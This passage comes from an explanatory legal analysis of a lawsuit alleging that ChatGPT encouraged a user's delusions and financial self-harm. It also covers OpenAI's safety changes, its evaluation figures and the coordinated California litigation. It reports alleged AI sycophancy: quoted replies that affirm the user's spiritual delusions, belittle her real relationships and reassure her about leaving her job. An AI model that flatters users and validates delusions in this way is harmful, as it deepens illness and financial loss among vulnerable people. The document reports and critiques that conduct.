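No ruling on these defences has been reported in the coordinated proceeding. In August 2026 Judge Ethan Schulman was still approving the plaintiffs' leadership team, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). A federal judge may decide some of the questions first in *Lyons v. OpenAI*, which also includes strict liability, negligence and UCL claims. In April 2026 the judge declined to pause that case, according to the Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over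 chatbot role won't be halted* (2026), but did not decide whether the defences were sound.

### Misuse and terms of use

OpenAI has already used this defence against Adam Raine's parents. In its November 2025 response, it blamed his "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use" of ChatGPT, Futurism reported. It also pointed to its terms, which prohibit using the chatbot for suicide or self-harm. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, objected that Adam had used ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act", according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025).

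The defence doesn't apply well to Madden. Talking about spirituality is an ordinary use of a chatbot, and California law also requires makers to allow for foreseeable misuse. OpenAI could still argue that she should not have trusted ChatGPT with her finances. It made a similar argument in the Winters case, citing terms that warn users not to rely on ChatGPT as their only source of medical guidance. But a warning like that is about wrong answers and wouldn't alert a user that the chatbot might encourage a delusion.

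If Madden was careless, California law would normally reduce her compensation without ending her claim. But she lives in North Carolina, and California courts sometimes apply the law of the state where an injury happened. North Carolina doesn't recognise strict liability in product cases, and it generally awards nothing to a plaintiff whose own negligence contributed to the harm. If her losses were $100,000 and a jury held her 20% responsible, she would receive $80,000 under California law and possibly nothing under North Carolina law. Her lawyers would no doubt argue that California law should apply because OpenAI made its design decisions there.

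### Would it have happened anyway?

A substantial factor must be more than trivial, but it need not be the only cause. If Madden would have suffered the same harm without the defect, the defect was not a substantial factor. She therefore has to compare what happened with what would have happened if she had used a safer ChatGPT.

In the Raine case, OpenAI argued that Adam had reported suicidal thoughts dating from years before he used ChatGPT, and that the chatbot had directed him to crisis resources or trusted people more than 100 times. No similar history or count has been made public in Madden's case. If her medical records showed an earlier illness, she could still claim for any worsening. Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm* describes such a suit, by a man with bipolar disorder who alleges that ChatGPT drove him deeper into his delusions. Worsening is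 easier to prove than the claim by Madden's lawyers that ChatGPT induced her delusions.

Coincidence is a real possibility with so many users. Roughly 25 people in every 100,000 develop a psychotic illness for the first time each year. At that rate, about 200,000 of ChatGPT's 800 million users would do so each year even if it had no effect on anyone's mental health. Some of them would discuss their delusions with it, and their logs might closely resemble Madden's excerpts. OpenAI's 0.07% figure doesn't resolve the question of causation, because it includes everyone who shows signs of illness, whatever the cause.

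Her lawyers' petition offers little scientific evidence. It states that chatbots "can cause psychosis in unsuspecting users" without citing a source. The research cited nearby includes a pilot study of chatbots meant to ease the psychological burden on young cancer patients and a review of brain-imaging research on schizophrenia. Neither examined people who became delusional while using a chatbot.

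Clinicians have begun to publish more relevant evidence. In 2025 the psychiatrist Joseph Pierre and colleagues at the University of California, San Francisco described a 26-year-old woman with no history of psychosis who came to believe she could communicate with her dead brother through a chatbot. They had her chat logs, in which the chatbot reassured her that she wasn't crazy. She had also been short of sleep and taking prescribed stimulants, so her case alone can't show how much the chatbot contributed.

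Søren Dinesen Østergaard's group at Aarhus University in Denmark searched the health records of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients and found a few dozen whose chatbot use appeared to have harmed them, including by worsening delusions. These patients were already receiving psychiatric care, the researchers had no comparison group, and the records covered only chatbot use that staff wrote down. The two studies make it plausible that a chatbot can worsen delusions, but a jury could not use either one to determine how likely it is that a chatbot caused Madden's delusions.

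Madden's own chat logs may be more persuasive. If they show that ChatGPT introduced the idea of celestial parents and she adopted it days later, they would support her case. If she already had the fully formed belief when she brought it to ChatGPT, she would have to argue that ChatGPT strengthened it. Experts could also compare the logs with her sleep, medical history and messages to friends, and check whether she improved after she stopped using ChatGPT.

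The cause of Madden's financial losses is a separate question from the cause of her delusions. Even if she would have become delusional anyway, she might have kept her job if nobody had reassured her about leaving it. The published excerpts are stronger evidence on this point, because several respond directly to her worries about work or debt.

### Discoveries that could be checked

Allan Brooks and Jacob Irwin have an advantage over Madden here, because an expert can tell a jury that Brooks's formula and Irwin's faster-than-light technology don't work, and that ChatGPT was therefore wrong to praise them.

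No expert can testify that Madden is not a "starseed", and an American court wouldn't let a jury decide the question. The US Supreme Court held in *United States v. Ballard* (1944) that jurors may not judge whether religious beliefs are true. That fraud case involved a new age movement whose leaders claimed to be divine messengers.

Madden's lawyers would do better to concentrate on statements about ordinary life, such as those about her friends, who were real, and her debts, which her bank would expect her to repay. They could also argue that the danger didn't depend on whether her beliefs were true. A careful human adviser can respect someone's faith and still tell her not to empty her bank account.

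### Which losses she could recover

| Loss | Strict liability or negligence | UCL |
|---|---|---|
| Lost wages | Yes, for a reasonable period | No |
| Debt and bank charges | Possibly, in part | No |
| Psychiatric care | Yes | No |
| Emotional distress | Yes, if the court accepts the type of injury | No |
| ChatGPT subscription, if she paid for one | Possibly | Yes |
| Warnings or design changes | Unlikely | Yes |

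To recover lost wages, Madden would have to show that she would have stayed in her job without ChatGPT's influence. She could normally recover wages only up to the point when she could reasonably have returned to work. Medical costs are simpler to calculate, but she can recover them only if ChatGPT caused or worsened the condition that required treatment.

Overdraft fees and interest are clear losses, but some of the money Madden borrowed may have paid for rent or food she would have needed anyway. If she also recovered her lost wages, compensation for those expenses could pay her twice. Her lawyers would need to identify the spending she would not otherwise have done.

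All of this depends on Madden proving an injury to her health. Courts generally don't award damages for purely financial losses under strict liability, and they often refuse them in negligence cases too. If a jury found that ChatGPT had encouraged her to borrow but had neither caused nor worsened her illness, she might recover nothing for the debt.

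## How OpenAI and the courts have responded

OpenAI first responded to the seven suits with a short statement to reporters. The company called the situations "incredibly heartbreaking" and said it was reviewing the filings to understand the details, as Ortutay reported in *He was 17 and asked ChatGPT for help* (2025). In the statement, OpenAI neither conceded that GPT-4o was defective or that ChatGPT had harmed anyone, nor disputed any of the plaintiffs' accounts.

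OpenAI's *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), a post from 25 November, is mostly about Adam Raine. OpenAI objected that his parents' complaint had quoted "selective portions" of his chats, and it gave the court the transcripts under seal. The post refers to other suits only in a note at the end, where OpenAI said it was reviewing "new legal filings".

OpenAI could make the same objection to Madden's excerpts. She could answer it by releasing more of the conversation, but that would put months of private messages on the public record. Raine's parents faced the same choice and, according to a December update to the post, chose to keep only part of the transcripts under seal.

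In *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), published on 27 February, OpenAI asked people to reserve judgment because initial filings often leave out relevant circumstances. None of these statements mentions Madden or disputes a particular message she quotes. Companies rarely argue about one person's psychiatric history in a blog post, so the omission doesn't imply that OpenAI has no answer.

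### Changes to ChatGPT

OpenAI has said more about its safety work. On 3 October 2025 it updated ChatGPT's default model, a version of GPT-5, to respond better to people in distress, according to its *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025). The update came five weeks after the Raine suit was filed but a month before Madden sued, so it can't have been a response to her suit.

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes how the company made the update. OpenAI wrote detailed guides to good and bad replies in sensitive conversations, then used them to train and score the model. More than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care practitioners helped, for instance by writing ideal replies to sample prompts and rating different models' replies.

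OpenAI also revised its Model Spec. Models should now avoid affirming "ungrounded beliefs that potentially relate to mental or emotional distress" and should respect users' real-world relationships. If Madden's quotations are accurate, the message about her parents playing roles in a story "too small for your soul" would probably violate both guidelines.

In an example OpenAI published, a user writes that aircraft are stealing her thoughts and begs for help. ChatGPT replies that no aircraft can do that, suggests a breathing exercise and asks whether she would talk to a friend or a doctor. This is a good answer to a frightened person, but someone who is delighted to learn that she is a "cosmic traveler" shows far fewer signs of distress. A model that treated every new age belief as a symptom would also insult many healthy people. A harder test is whether ChatGPT would notice when such a user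 starts giving up her job and savings.

By late October OpenAI had also expanded access to crisis hotlines, added reminders to take breaks during long sessions and begun routing sensitive conversations to safer models. A person who has selected GPT-4o can now receive a reply from a different model, but only if the system recognises the conversation as sensitive. A reply from late 2025 therefore may not have come from the model the user selected.

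In its February 2026 update, OpenAI promised a "trusted contact" feature that would let adults choose someone to be notified if the user may need support. The plaintiffs want a similar alert sent to a user's emergency contact. OpenAI's version is voluntary, so Madden would have needed to name a contact before the chatbot convinced her, as she alleges, that her friends weren't real.

### How much the replies improved

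OpenAI published three measurements of how the October model handles possible psychosis, mania and related symptoms.

| What OpenAI measured | Who or what graded the replies | Older model | Result for the new model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recent real conversations | OpenAI's own estimate | GPT-5, August version | 65% fewer unsatisfactory replies |
| 677 replies in difficult conversations | Psychiatrists and psychologists | GPT-4o | 39% fewer unsatisfactory replies |
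| More than 1,000 difficult conversations | Automated graders | Previous GPT-5 | 92% satisfactory, up from 27% |

Only the clinicians' result compares the new model with the one Madden blames. It supports her argument that a safer design was possible, but the announcement doesn't give the failure rates. If GPT-4o had given 50 unsatisfactory replies in 100 difficult cases, a 39% reduction would still leave about 30. The clinicians also disagreed fairly often about what counted as a good reply, with agreement ranging from 71% to 77% across the mental health, suicide and emotional reliance tests.

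The jump from 27% to 92% overstates the improvement. OpenAI built the test around cases that its existing models handled badly, so almost any different model would have had an advantage over them. The company also trained the new model with the same guides it used for scoring. By the automated graders' count, the failure rate fell 89%, from 73% to 8%, which is more than twice the improvement the clinicians saw over GPT-4o. Both results could be right, since the two tests used different conversations and different older models, but the clinicians' figure is safer to rely on.

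The 27% score could also matter to Madden because OpenAI released GPT-5 in August and didn't deploy the improved version until October. The earlier version may have written any messages she received between those releases, and it handled difficult conversations about delusions poorly on OpenAI's own test.

None of these results shows how ChatGPT would handle the slow decline that Madden describes. OpenAI did report more than 95% reliability in long conversations, but that result was for self-harm and suicide. In February 2026 it said it was developing tests that simulate extended conversations about mental health. It has also added non-suicidal mental health emergencies to its standard safety tests for future models, which implies that those tests did not cover them when it released GPT-4o.

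### How many users are at risk

OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of weekly users and 0.01% of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania. It warned that both figures could change materially as its methods improve.

False alarms are a serious problem with estimates this small. Suppose that 3 users in 10,000 really show such signs, and the detection system finds all of them but also wrongly flags 4 of the other 9,997. OpenAI would then report 7 in 10,000, or 0.07%, though more than half of those flagged would be false alarms. The system could also miss real cases, which would lower the estimate. OpenAI acknowledged this trade-off and compared it to testing for a rare disease.

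City AM's *ChatGPT*, an article critical of the update, called it "an illusion of care" and argued that vulnerable people remained at risk with hundreds of millions using the service each week. The point about scale is fair, because a 65% reduction leaves about a third of the unsatisfactory replies in place, and even a small share of so many conversations involves a lot of people. But "illusion" goes too far, because clinicians who compared the replies found an improvement. OpenAI describes these conversations as extremely rare and says there is more work to do.

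On 14 October 2025 OpenAI also introduced an expert council on well-being and AI. OpenAI's *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025) describes the members' role as advising, asking questions and helping to define healthy use of AI, so they can influence the company but cannot stop a release. ICT&health's *OpenAI establishes welfare council for ChatGPT* (2025) repeated a criticism from the technology site Ars Technica that none of the eight members specialised in suicide prevention. OpenAI was consulting its separate group of clinicians on suicide, which partly answers the criticism.

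### The retirement of GPT-4o

OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, when it released GPT-5, but restored it for paying subscribers after they objected. It withdrew the model again on 13 February 2026, after announcing the decision on 29 January (OpenAI, 2026). Developers could still use GPT-4o through OpenAI's programming interface, and business and education customers kept it in custom versions of ChatGPT until 3 April, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*.

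OpenAI said it retired GPT-4o because few people used it. Only 0.1% of users still chose the model on a given day, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026). ChatGPT has more than 900 million weekly users, so that could still be hundreds of thousands of people. Retiring an unpopular model isn't an admission that it was defective, and OpenAI retired several others on the same day.

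The earlier protest may be more useful in court than the retirement. Some users had grown attached to GPT-4o, which was known for a people-pleasing style, according to The Decoder. Madden's lawyers could present that attachment as the psychological dependency they warn about, while OpenAI could cite the same users as proof that people valued the model's style and were worse off without it.

The August reversal also makes it harder to tell which model Madden was using. If she had the free version, she probably lost access to GPT-4o when GPT-5 arrived. But if she was paying, she could have switched back to GPT-4o and kept using it until she sued.

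### The request for one judge

On 14 November 2025, eight days after filing Madden's suit, her lawyers asked the Judicial Council of California, which makes policy for the state's courts, to coordinate it with the six other suits and the Raine case, according to the Superior Court of California file. Coordination puts suits from different California counties before one judge when they raise common questions.

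The lawyers estimated that preparing the eight cases would require questioning at least 20 corporate employees, 15 experts and 25 other witnesses under oath. Doing this separately for each case would be slow and expensive. Madden has more reason than most to share the cost, because her financial losses may well be smaller than her experts' fees.

They relied on *McGhan Medical v. Superior Court* (1992), in which a judge had refused to coordinate about 600 breast implant cases because the implants, manufacturers and injuries differed. An appeal court disagreed, holding that the parties could prepare for trial better together. Coordination was easier to argue for in the ChatGPT suits because they involved a single product and largely the same defendants.

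In December the council appointed a judge to consider the request (Kerschner, Ross and Gibbons, Law360, 2026). Judge Stephen Murphy heard it on 30 January 2026. OpenAI supported coordination, but Raine's father and First County Bank, which is suing over the killing of Suzanne Adams by her son, opposed it.

Murphy's order doesn't give their reasons, but avoiding delay is the obvious one. The Raine case was more than two months older than Madden's, and OpenAI had already responded to it in detail. OpenAI, though, stood to gain from answering the same questions only once. It had also scheduled a 19 February hearing on its own request to pause proceedings, which Murphy cancelled because his order made it unnecessary.

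### What the February order decided

On 3 February Murphy granted the request and coordinated twelve suits, including Madden's, as the *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (JCCP 5431). He classified them as complex, recommended San Francisco as the location and chose the appeal court that would review the rulings. The Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) counted thirteen suits. The thirteenth is probably *Knowlton v. OpenAI*, which the plaintiffs' lawyers had listed in a spreadsheet but Murphy left out because he had no evidence that they had given proper notice.

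Tech Justice Law's *Case Update* called the coordination a "significant procedural development". Murphy decided that the cases had enough in common for one judge to manage, but he did not rule on whether ChatGPT was defective or had harmed Madden.

He also didn't merge the suits into one, so Madden keeps her own claims and would have to prove her own injuries. Coordinated cases don't need to go to trial together. But the important early rulings in her case will also apply to plaintiffs whose cases are quite different. For example, if the judge decides that ChatGPT isn't a product, all of them would be affected.

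The order also paused every case until a trial judge was appointed. During the pause, nobody could file motions about evidence or proceed with challenges to the complaints. Parties who were already exchanging evidence still had to try in good faith to settle their disagreements about it. On 27 February, OpenAI expected the court to name a judge within days.

### The case since then

Judge Ethan Schulman, who now presides, approved a leadership team for the plaintiffs on 4 August 2026, with four co-lead lawyers, one liaison and a six-member steering committee, according to MLex. He warned them to work together "without undue disagreement or delay" and said he would restructure the team if they didn't. Co-lead Rachel Lanier's firm also represents the Shamblins. The Lanier Law Firm's *Rachel Lanier Appointed Co-Lead Counsel in California ChatGPT Product Liability Litigation* put the number of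 coordinated suits at 19 by then.

Lead lawyers usually argue the shared motions and question the company's witnesses, while each plaintiff's own lawyers handle the facts of their client's case. This gives Madden the support of a much larger legal team, but that team may concentrate on the deaths. MLex summarised the whole litigation as alleging that ChatGPT guided people to suicide or self-harm, which leaves out the job, the debt and the spiritual messages at the centre of her suit.

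In their petition, the lawyers said they expected OpenAI to file a demurrer in every case, which is an argument that a claim fails in law even if everything the plaintiff alleges is true. If Madden's claims survive a demurrer, OpenAI would have to dispute the facts she alleges, and the two sides would examine her full chat logs. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) notes that this exchange of evidence may also reveal which additional safeguards were feasible.

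Schulman would then have to decide which cases go to trial first. Judges in large coordinated proceedings often start with a few test cases, whose results help both sides estimate what the remaining cases are worth. Madden's lawyers told the Judicial Council that settlements in such litigation almost always follow coordination, so her case could end without a jury hearing it.

### Later suits against OpenAI

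More people have since sued OpenAI over similar harms. Bernard and Hendrix reported that Tech Justice Law and its partners filed four more private suits in October 2026 and expect them to join Madden's proceeding. Two of the new plaintiffs, Mariah Hill and Garrett Works, allege "AI-induced psychosis". Hill's account may be the closest to Madden's, since her lawyers say ChatGPT exploited her longing to communicate with a dead loved one (Tech Justice Law, 2026). In an earlier suit, filed in May, Paul Hebert alleges that OpenAI failed to respond to four suicide notifications in 2025, according to Tech Observer.

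States have also begun suing OpenAI. Florida did so in June 2026, and the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia followed on 14 October. Texas also sued that month, according to Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*. In the eight suits filed on 14 October, the states mainly accuse OpenAI of making false claims about safety, especially to parents, though they also mention encouragement of delusions. Madden's home state, North Carolina, isn't among the ten. A state can generally win a consumer protection case without proving that a product made a particular person ill. Even if the states won, Madden would still have to prove that ChatGPT caused her illness, which is the hardest part of her case.
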